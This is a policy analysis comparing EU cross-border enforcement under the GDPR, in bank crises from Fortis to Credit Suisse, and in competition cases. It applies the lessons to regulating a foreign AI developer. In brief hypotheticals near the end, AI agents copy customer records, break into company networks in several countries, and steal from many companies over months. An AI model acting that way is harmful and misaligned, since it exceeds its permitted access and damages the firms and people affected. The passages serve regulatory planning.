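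Final cross-border decisions have become much more frequent. Ryan and Toner counted 197 between May 2018 and July 2021, or about five a month, in *Europe's enforcement paralysis* (2021), written for the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a human rights organisation that has campaigned for tougher enforcement. The Board counted an average of 48 a month in 2025. Ryan and Toner worked mainly from the register, which has gaps, while the Board used the shared database, so the real increase is probably somewhat less than ninefold.

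### How long cases take

None of these figures shows how long a case lasts. In 2021 Ryan and Toner urged the Commission to have authorities publish quarterly how many days each case took from first complaint to draft decision and then to final decision. The Board's cooperation figures for 2025 still give the number of procedures but not their duration.

The evidence on duration therefore comes mostly from individual cases, and the large technology cases took years. Privacy groups filed several complaints on 25 May 2018, the day the GDPR took effect. The European Parliament complained in a resolution, cited by Gentile and Lynskey, that the Irish regulator had not decided them three years later. ICCL's *Economic & Reputational Risk of the DPC's Failure* (2021) describes a complaint about real-time bidding, the auctions in which websites broadcast data about a visitor to advertisers. The Irish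 regulator took eleven months to open an inquiry, limited to Google's system, and almost 1,000 days after receiving detailed evidence it had not acted to stop the practice. Johnny Ryan, who made the complaint, also wrote or co-wrote the ICCL reports on the regulator's record, so he was not a neutral observer, though that does not make his counts wrong.

Authorities can be slow even in purely national cases. Among the national cases the Board selected for its 2025 report, the Czech authority took two years to fine a real estate company that had opened its client database to a marketer. The Austrian authority spent 16 months on a case about tracking cookies in school software, and the Danish authority spent nine months examining a broadcaster's log-in rules. These are only examples, but they suggest that when a cross-border case is slow, the border is not the only cause.

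Appeals add more time. WhatsApp challenged a decision the Board made in 2021, and the EU's Court of Justice ruled in February 2026 on an appeal about whether WhatsApp could bring that challenge.

### Objections and votes

A formal objection goes to a Board vote only if the lead authority refuses to accept it, so the number of votes is a minimum count of serious disagreements. Judging by the Board's yearly numbering, it made one dispute decision in 2020, one in 2021, five in 2022 and two in 2023, which is well under 1 percent of the decisions in the register. Nearly all of them went against Ireland. According to *5 years* (Ryan, 2023), only one other country had lost such a vote by early 2023, and only once. The two 2023 decisions concerned Meta and TikTok, for which Ireland is also the lead authority. The Irish regulator challenged three of the 2022 decisions in court, arguing that the Board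 had exceeded its powers, and lost in January 2025.

The Board made no binding decisions in 2025, which it attributes to growing consensus. Some evidence supports this. Ireland issued only four fines that year, but they totalled €530.8 million, so at least one exceeded €130 million, and the other authorities let it pass without forcing a vote. But authorities may also object less because objecting is difficult. Gentile and Lynskey point out that an objector must show that the draft puts people's rights, or the free flow of data, at significant risk, and that disagreeing with the lead on the merits is not enough. The small number of binding mediations at the European Banking Authority is ambiguous for a similar reason.

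### The dispute over Ireland

Between May 2018 and May 2021, authorities referred 393 complaints to Ireland, 21 percent of all the complaints they passed to one another. Luxembourg, where Amazon and PayPal have their European headquarters, received about 160, between 8 and 9 percent. Ryan and Toner obtained these figures through freedom of information requests. The figures show where the firms are and that a few authorities receive a large share of the referred complaints, but not why the firms chose those countries.

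ICCL's figures on how Ireland handled its cases became the standard evidence that Ireland was delaying enforcement, but the Irish regulator disputed the impression they gave. The two sides' percentages differ mainly because they counted different things. ICCL lowered one of its percentages after the Board added a missing decision to the register, and ICCL's *5 years* (2023) now gives the revised figure.

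| Claim | Count behind it |
|---|---|
| Ireland had decided 2 percent of its cases (ICCL, April 2021) | Four final decisions in the 196 cross-border cases it led at the end of 2020 |
| 98 percent of major cases were unresolved (Ryan and Toner, 2021) | Four draft decisions in the 164 cross-border cases it led in May 2021 |
| 80 percent of cases were concluded (Irish regulator) | All cases it had received under the GDPR |
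| The Board had overruled 75 percent of Irish decisions (Ryan, 15 May 2023) | Six of eight cross-border decisions that followed an investigation |
| The Board had overruled 67 percent (ICCL, 31 May 2023) | Six of nine, after the addition to the register |

The 98 percent figure gives a month-old case the same weight as a three-year-old one, so an authority with many new cases looks worse. Ireland still did far worse than others by the same measure. Spain, for example, had sent 41 drafts and had 38 cases left, so 48 percent of its cases were unresolved. The comparison is a weaker guide to effort, because a dispute with a hotel over a deleted account takes much less work than one with Google over its advertising system.

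The percentage overruled is based on very few decisions. Three of the six votes concerned closely related questions about Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, so they hardly tested the regulator's judgement independently. "Overruled" also covers different results. In the Twitter case, the Board lacked the evidence to establish the further infringements that several authorities alleged. The final fine was €450,000, although the German authority had wanted between €7.3 million and €22 million. In the WhatsApp case, the Board's intervention quadrupled the fine.

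Ryan left out amicable settlements, which made up 83 percent of the cross-border complaints that Ireland closed, according to the regulator's statistics. Including them would make the overruled share much smaller. However, Ryan argues that settling with repeat offenders, or over practices that affect many people, goes against the Board's guidelines. If he is right, some of the settlements are evidence of leniency.

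The regulator's 80 percent figure and ICCL's 2 percent figure can both be true. Gentile and Lynskey cite an Irish parliamentary committee that found confusion over when a case counted as "concluded" or "resolved". The same committee compared Ireland's four decisions with 852 in Austria and 700 in Spain. That appears to compare only the cross-border cases Ireland led with all the cases the other two authorities decided.

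Helen Dixon, who headed the Irish regulator at the time, answered the charge of softness with different figures. RTÉ, Ireland's public broadcaster, reported in 2023 that she had cited 17 large inquiries concluded in the previous year and more than €1 billion in fines, two-thirds of the European total. These figures are strong evidence against the claim that the office did nothing, but weaker evidence against the claim that it was lenient, because fines grow with the size of the firm and, as the WhatsApp case shows, other authorities were responsible for some of the money.

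Fines have stayed high since then. Ireland imposed more than €652 million in 2024, according to *Data protection*, a review by the law firm A&L Goodbody. Ireland's €530.8 million in 2025 was about 46 percent of the total for the 30 countries in the Board's table. France came close with €486.9 million from 84 fines, while Luxembourg issued seven fines totaling €216,061. The 2021 figure of "98 percent unresolved" therefore no longer describes the Irish regulator, though it still fairly describes the network's first three years.

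### Tax or the regulator

Apple opened its site in Cork in 1980, and Google and Facebook chose Dublin for their European headquarters in the 2000s, drawn by low corporate tax and an English-speaking workforce. The one-stop-shop for data protection began in 2018, so it cannot explain those choices. It may explain why firms stayed, since it gave those already there a valuable new benefit.

A firm's lead authority depends on where the firm takes its decisions about personal data. A firm could in principle move that function to another country and keep its tax arrangements, and such a move would reveal a preference for one regulator. Few firms seem to have done this. About thirty firms appear in both ICCL's 2021 and 2023 lists of technology companies and their lead authorities. Only eBay changed country, from Ireland to Germany, and ICCL may simply have corrected an error. If eBay did move, it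 left the authority that critics considered the most lenient.

Firms that chose a European base after the GDPR took effect are more informative, because they knew the rules when they chose. TikTok is one example, but by the time it set up in Dublin, the city also had a large pool of people who knew how to run a platform's European operations, so even its choice does not isolate the regulator's influence. The available evidence shows that firms are concentrated in Ireland, which benefits them if the lead authority is slow, but it does not show that they went there for that reason.

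### Why the large cases were slow

Gentile and Lynskey trace much of the problem to the lead authority's control of the case. The lead largely decides alone what to investigate, what sanction to impose and whether the firm has complied. If it sets the scope too narrowly, a vote at the end cannot correct that. In the Twitter case, the Irish regulator limited its inquiry to whether the firm had notified a data breach properly. When other authorities alleged wider failings, it was too late to pursue them because nobody had collected the evidence.

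By 2023 Ryan had concluded that funding was not the main cause in Ireland, although in early 2021 ICCL had thought that slowing budget growth was probably a significant factor. The Irish budget had by then risen to €23 million, among the five largest in the EU. In 2021 Ireland already had more money than Spain, €19.1 million against €15.8 million, yet Spain had produced ten times as many draft decisions in cross-border cases.

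Eight technology companies accounted for 87 percent of the cross-border complaints to Ireland, and a single one of them can outspend any regulator in Europe. Regulators also need technical skills, but Ryan and Toner found that only 9.7 percent of staff at EU authorities were technology specialists, and that more than half of the member states had four or fewer. An authority with so few specialists could struggle to check a firm's claims about its software, whatever the authority's total budget.

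Differences in national procedure also cause friction. The GDPR has few rules on how an authority must run a case, so the lead authority applies its own country's administrative law. Gentile and Lynskey cite reports that the Irish regulator asked organisations for more proof that they could represent complainants after the Norwegian or Czech authority had already accepted their complaints. Authorities could even disagree about what a "draft decision" had to contain, so they ended up negotiating over procedure as well as the case.

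Some constitutional lawyers think the largest cases need central enforcement because common procedures are not enough. They propose a new EU data protection authority that would take over cases affecting people across the Union, depending on how many people and countries are involved, how serious the threat is, how complex the case is and where the firm comes from. It could also hand cases back to national authorities. If a Hungarian pizzeria sent unwanted adverts to Austrian customers, the Hungarian and Austrian authorities would still handle the case.

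They mainly argue that the present system lets a non-European firm choose its own supervisor and makes one small country pay for protecting everyone else. Every inspector the Irish regulator assigns to Meta is unavailable for complaints about an Irish employer or hospital. They add that no EU law could harmonise every national rule on quorums, the burden of proof or how an office divides its work. The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees supervision by an independent authority as part of the right to data protection, so they also argue that a system that cannot supervise the largest firms falls short of that right.

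Competition law offers a precedent for a central authority, since the Commission already decides on mergers above a certain size. The main objection comes from the banking research described earlier. A central authority would still need people who know the firm, and local inspectors borrowed from the Irish regulator might not look very hard. The EU would probably have to hire its own investigators, as the European Central Bank did in part.

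These explanations predict different things. If money were the main cause, more money should have brought more decisions. Ireland issued more large fines as its budget grew, but the Board's votes against it came in the same years, so either could have been responsible. If national procedures were the main cause, small cases would be slow as well. If home bias were at work, delay would be worst where the firm matters to the national economy. Luxembourg is also small and has a global firm to supervise, but Ryan found 30 of its cross-border decisions that followed an investigation in the register by late 2022, compared with five from Ireland, or eight if three from January 2023 are included. This suggests the lead regulator's circumstances matter as well as the system's design, although the two countries' cases may have differed a great deal.

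The most plausible explanation combines these causes. Whatever made the Irish regulator slow or narrow, the one-stop-shop gave the other authorities few ways to correct it until it had issued a draft decision. ICCL also saw that criticism could give the regulator a new domestic reason not to wait. It warned the Irish parliament that Ireland would lose jobs and influence if other countries began to bypass the regulator.

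### The new deadlines

The EU responded with Regulation (EU) 2025/2518 of the European Parliament and Council, *laying down additional procedural rules on the enforcement of Regulation (EU) 2016/679* (2025). The Commission proposed it in July 2023. Negotiators later added the deadlines for draft decisions, according to the European Parliament's *Further specifying procedural rules*.

The authority that receives a complaint will have six weeks to send it to the presumed lead, which then has six weeks to confirm that it is competent. From that confirmation, the lead has 15 months to produce a draft decision, or 12 in simple cases. Within the first three months it must send the other authorities a summary of the main facts, the scope of the investigation and possible corrective measures. They have four weeks to comment and the lead has four weeks to reply, with two more weeks for each side in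 complex cases. If the authorities cannot agree on the scope of a complaint-based case, the lead must ask the Board for an urgent binding decision. The Irish regulator opened the Twitter inquiry itself, so this rule would not have sent that argument to the Board, but the other authorities would still have seen the planned scope early enough to comment on it.

The lead and the other authorities must also exchange relevant material within a week of its becoming available, including their demands to the firm and the documents the firm sends back. Under the old rules, the head of Hamburg's authority complained that he heard nothing back about cases he had transferred to Ireland. The one-week rule could matter more than the 15-month deadline in a fast-moving incident, because it gives the firm's records to authorities that cannot demand them.

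The procedure can still take nearly three years without any authority missing a deadline. Suppose someone complains in early April 2027 and every authority uses all the time it has. The lead confirms its role at the end of June 2027 and must produce a draft by the end of September 2028, or September 2029 with the full 12-month extension. A dispute over the draft then adds about four and a half months, so the firm receives a final decision in February 2030. A dispute over scope would add more time, because the time limit is paused while the Board decides.

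Missing the deadline has only mild consequences. The late decision stands, though a court may take the delay into account if a complainant sues the authority for inaction. The presumption of urgency, which lets another authority act in its own country, applies only if the lead has first extended its deadline. If the lead lets the original 15 months pass without an extension, the other authorities would have to prove urgency in the usual way.

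The regulation also generally bars an authority from objecting to a case's scope late in the process if it did not comment in the first weeks, unless the lead authority fails to investigate the agreed scope or new facts reveal a significant risk. This should prevent surprises at the end of a case, but small authorities will have to study far more cases early on to preserve their right to object.

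The rules apply from 2 April 2027, and only to cases opened or lodged after that date (Matheson, *GDPR Procedural Regulation*), so they will not speed up cases already in the backlog. The first 15-month deadlines will expire in the second half of 2028, and annual statistics before then can't show whether they work. Arthur Cox (2025), a law firm whose clients face such cases, calls the new timetable tight for complex investigations but still expects lengthy exchanges between authorities with very different views.

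### Competition and banking

The competition rules have so far made it easier than the GDPR to measure how long cases take. A national authority must notify the Commission when it takes its first formal investigative step and again before it orders an end to an infringement. The time between the two notices shows how long the case took to reach a planned decision. An average based on these dates would leave out cases that an authority drops, because they never produce the second notice. It would also leave out the months or years before the first formal step, when a cartel may already be raising prices.

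A college of bank supervisors has four months to agree on a bank's capital requirements, so the time it takes is a poor measure of how well it works. It can meet on schedule and agree on time even if the home supervisor has not shared its most serious doubts. It would be more useful to know what share of decisions end with the home and host supervisors deciding separately, and what the host knew at that point.

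### Averages and emergencies

In all three networks, even a reliable average duration would be a poor guide to how long an emergency would take, because it would mostly reflect routine cases. If an authority closes 99 requests for data access in six months each and one case against a global platform in four years, its average is about six and a half months. Averages also usually cover only closed cases, so an authority that settles the easy complaints and leaves the platform case open reports an average of six months and looks faster than if it had finished that case.

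The clock also normally starts with a complaint or on the day the lead regulator confirms its role. The harm done before then hardly matters in an ordinary access request, but if an AI agent is copying customer records from foreign companies, most of the damage may happen before any regulator has opened a case.

Emergencies also follow separate rules. A concerned authority that issues an urgent measure doesn't wait for a draft decision, so its speed depends on how early it hears of the harm and how strong its evidence is. A network whose members share what they know could therefore act quickly in a crisis, even if its final decisions are slow. If nobody outside the lead country has seen the firm's logs, the network might fail even if it closes routine cases quickly.

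Some of the cases most relevant to frontier AI have no lead authority, because the one-stop-shop covers only firms with an establishment in the EU. Each authority can act in its own country against a firm without one, but its decisions do not bind the other authorities. In 2025 the Board extended its ChatGPT taskforce to generative AI in general so that authorities could exchange information on their investigations of these firms. The count of one-stop-shop decisions excludes these cases.

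## Bank failures and scandals handled across borders

Individual bank crises show better than averages how regulators behave when they have only days to act. Parliaments, courts and supervisors have reconstructed several of these crises almost day by day, including what each country's authorities knew and when they told the others. European authorities also rehearsed for a cross-border crisis shortly before the worst one began.

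### Agreements and exercises before 2008

In 2003 the EU's bank supervisors and central banks signed a memorandum on how to work together in a crisis. In May 2005 the Luxembourg Presidency of the EU (2005) presented a second memorandum that added the finance ministries, which would have to pay for any rescue. It did not settle how they would share the cost. A former senior bank regulator told the journalist Stewart Fleming (2005) that nobody could be sure how the ministries would decide who should bail out a very large bank.

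The authorities tested the new memorandum in Frankfurt in April 2006 by simulating the collapse of a big bank with operations in several large countries (Parker, *Financial Times*, 2006). Finance ministers discussed the results in Helsinki in September and concluded that the voluntary arrangements had "the potential to work well", although Finland's minister added that cooperation needed more work. Mervyn King, the governor of the Bank of England, wanted the next exercise held before 2009, the planned date (Fleming, 2006). The euro area's central banks ran their own exercise in May 2006, which covered monetary policy operations among other tasks (European Central Bank, *Stress-testing of the Eurosystem's financial stability arrangements*, 2006).

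A third memorandum, in June 2008, encouraged countries that shared a large bank to agree on detailed plans for it, but did not commit anyone to intervene. Fortis collapsed less than four months later, before the 2009 exercise could take place.

### Fortis, September and October 2008

Fortis was a Belgian-Dutch banking and insurance group with large subsidiaries in Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg. The Belgian regulator, the CBFA, led supervision of the group, and the Dutch central bank, DNB, supervised its Dutch bank. In October 2007 Fortis and two other banks bought ABN AMRO, a large Dutch bank. Fortis agreed to pay €24 billion for its part just as credit was becoming hard to get.

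DNB had to approve the purchase. It judged the buyers' finances largely on information from their home supervisors, according to the Dutch House of Representatives' *Conclusions and recommendations*, which summarises a parliamentary inquiry into the crisis. Two of the three buyers, Fortis and Royal Bank of Scotland, were in severe trouble within a year.

In February 2008 DNB began an internal study, code-named Tristan, of what would happen if a bank like Fortis got into difficulty. *Fortis/ABN AMRO*, a chapter of the same Dutch House of Representatives inquiry, reports that the study expected the CBFA to lead in a crisis. DNB could hardly act alone, because Fortis's Dutch bank depended entirely on its Belgian parent for funding. If the bank needed public capital, the three governments would probably have to negotiate over who paid. All of these conclusions proved correct six months later.

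By June DNB was much more worried than the CBFA. It began to question Fortis directly, which the CBFA resented. On 2 July DNB's president, Nout Wellink, warned the Dutch finance minister, Wouter Bos. They agreed that protecting the Dutch financial system came first, even if it meant taking the Dutch banks out of the group. A senior ministry official later testified that Wellink also doubted whether the Belgian supervisor was giving him all the relevant information promptly. The ministry did little more until September. It barely knew whom to call in Brussels. A Dutch official had looked for a counterpart in the Belgian finance ministry the year before, but the Belgians had sent him from one office to another and back.

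The dates in the table come mainly from the European Commission's *Restructuring aid to Fortis Bank and Fortis Bank Luxembourg* (2008), its decision on whether the rescue broke state aid rules.

| Date in 2008 | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 September | The CBFA tells Fortis to take immediate measures |
| 26 September | Fortis's board expects to be €30 billion short of cash by Monday |
| 27–28 September | ING offers €1.50 a share and BNP Paribas €2; Belgium considers both too low, as the shares closed at €5.20 on Friday |
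| 28 September, evening | Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg announce a joint rescue of €11.2 billion |
| 29 September–3 October | Companies and institutions withdraw €35.9 billion |
| 3 October | The Netherlands buys the Dutch parts of Fortis for €16.8 billion |
| 5 October | Belgium buys the rest of Fortis Bank and announces the sale of 75 percent of it to BNP Paribas |

The joint rescue was already split by country, with each government agreeing to buy about 49 percent of its local subsidiary. As customers kept withdrawing money, DNB suspected that Fortis could no longer fund its Dutch bank and threatened to put it under trusteeship. At about three in the afternoon on 30 September, Bos, Wellink and the Dutch prime minister decided to try to acquire all the Dutch parts of Fortis. At half past four, the government began explaining the joint rescue to parliament.

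The Dutch and Belgian authorities had exchanged information for years, yet they assessed the situation differently and disagreed about how urgent it was, according to the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Report and Recommendations of the Cross-border Bank Resolution Group* (2010). In the economic models, the host supervisor acts too late because it cannot trust what the home supervisor tells it. In this case, the Dutch central bank (DNB) had largely reached its own view by the summer, but it had no power over the group.

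The Dutch inquiry concluded that both countries had intervened extremely late. It also called the Dutch authorities' dismissive attitude to foreign buyers for ABN AMRO "indefensible". The Netherlands transferred €66.8 billion to Fortis, including debts it took over, and about €32 billion of that was still outstanding when the inquiry reported. The price was largely determined by what Belgium said it needed to save the rest of the group. Belgium did better out of the rescue, and in 2013 it sold its remaining quarter of the bank at a gain of €900 million, according to the New Bagehot Project's *Belgium*, a case study from a Yale University programme.

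On 12 December 2008 the Court of Appeal in Brussels suspended the sale to BNP Paribas until shareholders had voted on it. They rejected the terms, the parties renegotiated, and the sale closed on 12 May 2009. Neither Belgian nor Dutch law let the authorities override shareholders in an emergency.

The Yale researchers suggest that the joint rescue might have held if the European Central Bank had supervised Fortis. A single supervisor would have ended the dispute over how weak the bank was, but the three national treasuries would still have had to provide the capital, so the dispute over money would have remained.

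### Icesave, October 2008

Two days after Belgium announced the sale of Fortis, Iceland's regulator took control of Landsbanki, one of the country's three big banks. Landsbanki had collected savings online under the name Icesave, in Britain from 2006 and in the Netherlands from May 2008. Because it used branches, Iceland was the home supervisor and Iceland's deposit guarantee fund covered the first €20,887 of each customer's savings.

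The Dutch guarantee scheme covered amounts above that, because DNB had let Landsbanki join it. The Dutch House of Representatives found that officials raised their doubts about this with DNB's leadership too late to affect the decision. DNB recognised the limits of the Icelandic fund only afterwards. The fund held very little money, the other Icelandic banks could not have covered the failure of one so large, and the Icelandic state was too small to be relied on. Here the home country lacked the means to cover depositors, whereas the models mostly describe a home supervisor that could act but prefers to wait.

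The host countries acted within days. On 8 October Britain froze Landsbanki's British assets under its anti-terrorism legislation. *The outer reach of state obligations under deposit guarantee schemes* (Petursson and Sigurbjörnsdottir, 2013) mentions the freeze among the political aspects of the dispute. On 9 October Bos promised Dutch savers they would get back up to €100,000. Two days later Iceland and the Netherlands agreed that the Dutch would advance the money Iceland's fund owed. The Dutch inquiry was not convinced that Bos's promise had been necessary but considered it a responsible risk, given the danger of social unrest.

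Settling who was liable took far longer. Icelandic voters rejected repayment terms in referendums in 2010 and 2011. The EFTA Surveillance Authority, which enforces European single market rules in Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein, then took Iceland to court with the European Commission's support. The EFTA Court dismissed the case on 28 January 2013 in its *Judgment in Case E-16/11 EFTA Surveillance Authority v Iceland ("Icesave")* (2013). It found that the law required Iceland to set up and supervise a guarantee scheme, but did not require the state itself to pay depositors when a crisis of that size overwhelmed the scheme.

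Carl Baudenbacher, who was president of the court at the time, has since defended the result, stressing that it protected Icelandic taxpayers from claims of about €4 billion plus interest. The legal scholar Albert Sanchez-Graells objected that the result made deposit guarantees much less effective across the single market. The title of his paper, *A bunch of perfectly useless deposit-guarantee schemes will do*, gives his opinion of what the law now required.

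Landsbanki's own assets eventually covered the deposits. By January 2013 its estate had repaid more than 90 percent of the minimum guarantee, according to a press report that TheMoneyIllusion (2013) reproduced. It finished repaying depositors' claims in early 2016. Most of the loss therefore fell on Landsbanki's other creditors. Savers got their money back quickly only because the British and Dutch governments paid them first and left the arguments until later.

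### Danske Bank's Estonian branch

At Fortis and Landsbanki, customers withdrawing their money forced the authorities to act. No such withdrawals forced action at the Estonian branch of Danske Bank, Denmark's largest bank. About €200 billion of suspicious payments flowed through the branch over several years, mostly for customers who lived outside Estonia. Denmark's supervisor was responsible for the bank as a whole, and Estonia's for checking that the branch followed the money-laundering rules. Each therefore had a reason to regard the branch as partly the other's responsibility.

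Russia's central bank warned both supervisors about money laundering and tax evasion linked to payments to the branch's clients, according to a confidential EBA document that Reuters saw and Euronews (2019) reported on. EBA staff concluded that neither had done enough about it, alleging failings from 2007 to 2014. Estonia's supervisor made the bank close its portfolio of non-resident customers in 2015.

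The European Banking Authority (EBA) opened a formal investigation of both supervisors in February 2019. Its panel proposed a finding that they had breached EU law in several ways, including in how they cooperated with each other. The decision was up to the EBA's Board of Supervisors, whose voting members are the heads of the national authorities. The Board rejected the proposal on 16 April, and the EBA's *EBA closes investigation into possible breach of Union law* (2019) announced the next day that the case was closed.

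Only one member state backed the finding, according to Giegold, a German member of the European Parliament. Vixio's *Estonia And Denmark Regulators Helped Vote Down EBA's Proposal* reported that the votes, made public two years later, showed the Danish and Estonian authorities had both voted to reject it. The margin was so wide that their votes did not change the result. The bigger problem was that almost every other voter ran an authority that might one day face the same kind of investigation.

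Pervenche Berès, who led the European Parliament's work on reforming the EBA, accused the supervisors of protecting each other. Agence Europe reported that several members acknowledged shortcomings but did not consider them breaches of the law, and that many argued the EU's rules on supervision and cooperation were not "clear and unconditional" enough to support a finding of breach. The Danish FSA (2019) treated the vote as a decision that it had not broken EU law. If the legal objection was right, that is more worrying than a cover-up, because duties to cooperate "closely" or "without delay" would be almost impossible to enforce against a regulator.

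In December 2022 Danske Bank pleaded guilty to fraud in the United States, which is outside the EU network, and agreed to forfeit about $2 billion.

Valdis Dombrovskis, then a vice-president of the Commission, demanded that the EBA change how it decides such cases, according to City A.M.'s *EU needs to overhaul money laundering safeguards, top official says*. The EU later went further and created a separate Anti-Money Laundering Authority, which opened in Frankfurt in July 2025. From 2028 it will directly supervise up to 40 financial firms that operate in many countries and carry a high risk of money laundering. A small executive board of full-time members will make the decisions about those firms. Berès had wanted the EBA to have independent board members of this kind. National supervisors will keep supervising the thousands of other firms, so the new authority will directly supervise a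 branch like Danske's only if the bank is one of those selected.

### Banco Popular, June 2017

Banco Popular, a large Spanish bank, lost large amounts of deposits in the spring of 2017. On 6 June the European Central Bank declared it failing or likely to fail, its first such declaration as a bank supervisor. By the next morning the Single Resolution Board (2017) had transferred all the bank's shares to Santander for one euro (European Parliament, 2017). Branches opened as usual, depositors lost nothing, and Spain's resolution authority, FROB (2017), said that public finances would not suffer.

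Shareholders and holders of Popular's riskiest debt lost their entire investment. Santander said it would raise €7 billion to cover Popular's capital shortfall, according to Central Banking's *ECB approves resolution of Spanish bank*. Critics asked whether Popular had been worth so little and whether the Board had valued it properly in the time available. GlobalCapital's *A year on from the Banco Popular resolution* (2018) was still discussing these questions.

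Investors brought many lawsuits, and the EU's General Court dismissed the first of them in June 2022. In June 2024 the Court of Justice ruled that investors could challenge only the Commission's endorsement of the Board's scheme, not the scheme itself. That ruling, which settled whose decision the sale had legally been, came seven years after the authorities sold the bank overnight.

### Credit Suisse, March 2023

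Credit Suisse was a Swiss bank with large businesses in the United States and Britain. After the 2008 crisis, regulators set up a standing crisis management group for each of the world's most important banks, made up of authorities from the bank's home country and its main host countries. Credit Suisse's group, which included Swiss, American and British authorities, spent years planning how Switzerland would turn the bank's debt into new capital if it failed, and how the other countries would recognise the conversion.

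Customers began withdrawing large sums from Credit Suisse in the autumn of 2022. The final run began on Wednesday 15 March 2023, and on Sunday 19 March the Swiss government announced that UBS, the other big Swiss bank, would take over Credit Suisse. The authorities set aside the prepared plan and used emergency law to let the takeover proceed without a shareholder vote, a step that had held up the Fortis sale for five months.

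The foreign members of the group knew the bank and the plan well. They could have protected the subsidiaries in their own countries, for example by stopping money from leaving, and had to approve the change of ownership of some of them, but they had no vote on whether Switzerland used the plan or arranged a merger. Authorities in countries outside the group had even less influence, and learned of some decisions when they became public.

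After investigating for a year and a half, a Swiss parliamentary committee blamed years of mismanagement at the bank and criticised the Swiss regulator for easing the bank's capital requirements. It credited the authorities with preventing a global financial crisis (Swiss Parliament, 2024). It also found that the Swiss authorities had shared information poorly with one another. Lawmakers rebuked them as secretive and mistrustful, according to a Reuters report in Daily Sabah (2024). The Swiss government welcomed the committee's positive view of the takeover (Swiss Federal Council, *Federal Council issues opinion on report of Parliamentary Investigation Committee*, 2024).

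Credit Suisse's shareholders received about 3 billion Swiss francs in UBS shares. Holders of a class of risky bonds worth about 16 billion francs received nothing, because the Swiss regulator ordered the bank to write the bonds off. In October 2025 a Swiss administrative court held that this order was unlawful, and the regulator appealed.

### Central power and speed

| Case | Authorities aware of trouble | First binding measure | Who decided | Who bore the loss |
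|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fortis | Early 2008 | 28 September 2008 | Three governments jointly, then each separately | Dutch state and Fortis's shareholders |
| Icesave | 2008 | 8 October 2008 | Each government for its own savers | Landsbanki's other creditors, with Britain and the Netherlands paying in advance |
| Danske Bank | 2007 | 2015 | Estonia's supervisor | The bank, through foreign penalties, and victims of the laundered crimes |
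| Banco Popular | Spring 2017 | 7 June 2017 | Single Resolution Board | Shareholders and holders of risky debt |
| Credit Suisse | Autumn 2022 | 19 March 2023 | Swiss authorities | Holders of risky debt and shareholders |

The Benelux governments announced a joint rescue three days after the CBFA's warning, and Switzerland disposed of a much larger bank than Popular over a long weekend without any central body above it. These dates offer little support for the idea that Popular went smoothly because a central body was in charge. In each case the authorities had to finish before markets or branches opened.

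Popular also had advantages that Fortis lacked. Its chairman already favoured a sale, and both Santander and BBVA, another Spanish bank, had been mentioned as buyers, according to the Oman Observer's *Spain's Banco Popular 'likely to fail'*. Popular had been looking for a buyer for weeks, so its figures were already in a data room for bidders to inspect. Nearly all of its business was in Spain, and one national authority carried out the whole scheme. Later that month the European Central Bank declared two banks in the Veneto region of Italy failing. The Single Resolution Board saw no public interest in a European scheme for them, and Italy wound them up under its own law with billions of euros of public money.

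The new rules did matter in two ways. The Board could wipe out shareholders without their consent, which neither Belgium nor the Netherlands could do in 2008. It could also accept a price of one euro. Belgium had turned down €2 a share for Fortis, and within days it was selling most of the bank to the same bidder. A national government finds it harder to sell a leading domestic bank cheaply to a foreign buyer, but the Board didn't face that objection with Popular because the buyer was Spanish.

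Central authority probably did more to make the decision binding than to speed it up. The Netherlands could abandon the Benelux agreement within two days because nothing bound it to stay, while Spain could not have withdrawn from the Popular scheme. The Popular case did not test whether a central decision would also hold when several countries have to share a loss.

### An AI developer supervised abroad

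The bank cases suggest that if a foreign developer's AI agent broke into company networks in several countries and the harm were visible, those countries would act within days, using whatever laws were available. Britain, for example, used an anti-terrorism act against a savings bank. A regulator might similarly freeze the developer's local assets or order local cloud providers to cut the agent off. Such orders can protect people from a service they log into, but they do little against an agent that attacks from servers abroad.

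Access to the developer's logs would help the affected countries but might not be enough. DNB had years of information about Fortis but could not persuade the CBFA that the matter was urgent. Regulators would do better to agree beforehand what evidence should trigger a suspension and who may order one. The 2006 exercise and DNB's study both nearly addressed the question that later caused the Fortis rescue to break down, but neither led to a commitment. The eight Nordic and Baltic countries rehearsed a regional banking crisis in January 2019. A similar AI exercise would be most useful if the participants had to sign a commitment at the end.

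The home country's regulator would largely decide the outcome for other countries. If it let the developer patch the model and keep it running, regulators elsewhere could object or restrict the model in their own countries, much as the foreign members of Credit Suisse's crisis group could. The Danske vote suggests that they should not count on a board of fellow regulators to censure the home regulator afterwards.

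In some ways, suspending an AI model would be easier than dealing with a failing bank. Nobody has to find billions of euros over a weekend, and a regulator can reverse a mistaken suspension, whereas a bank rarely survives one. The developer could switch back to an earlier version of the model, which would serve the same purpose as Popular's waiting buyer, provided that somebody had already checked that it was safe.

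Many AI harms would also lack the deadline that a bank run gives regulators. For example, an agent could steal a little from many companies for months. The Danske case is the closer precedent for such harms, and its supervisors took years to act.

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU's rules on general-purpose models, can act for all member states at once, which would avoid a split like the one over Fortis. But when the developer, its engineers and its servers are in the United States or China, the Office is in the position of a host supervisor. It can close a larger market than DNB could, but it has no authority over the home regulator. The Single Resolution Board, by contrast, dealt with a Spanish bank, a Spanish buyer and a Spanish authority that had to carry out its orders.

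## Competition cases shared between authorities

The Dutch central bank worried about Fortis for months but had no power over the group. A national competition authority with similar concerns about a foreign firm can open its own case. Several authorities can therefore investigate the same firm at once, so they need ways to avoid repeating or contradicting each other's work.

### Evidence and inspections

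Authorities usually start talking before any formal step. They share complaints and first impressions by phone, by email or in meetings, and discuss who should act and whether to search offices in several countries on the same day. Each authority must send a written notice around the time of its first formal step, but the notice does not reserve the case for the sender, according to *Allocation of cases*, a guide by GVH, Hungary's competition authority.

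Article 12 of the Council of the European Union's 2002 regulation lets competition authorities exchange confidential evidence. Suppose country A's authority searches Norda's head office and sends country B's authority emails about a rival's planned fees. Country A's law, not B's, determines whether the search was lawful.

B may also use the emails under its national competition law, but only if that leads to the same outcome as the EU rules. B may use them to punish a manager personally only if A's law provides a similar kind of penalty, or if A collected the emails with the same protection for the manager's defence that B's law requires. In the second case, B cannot use them to send the manager to prison.

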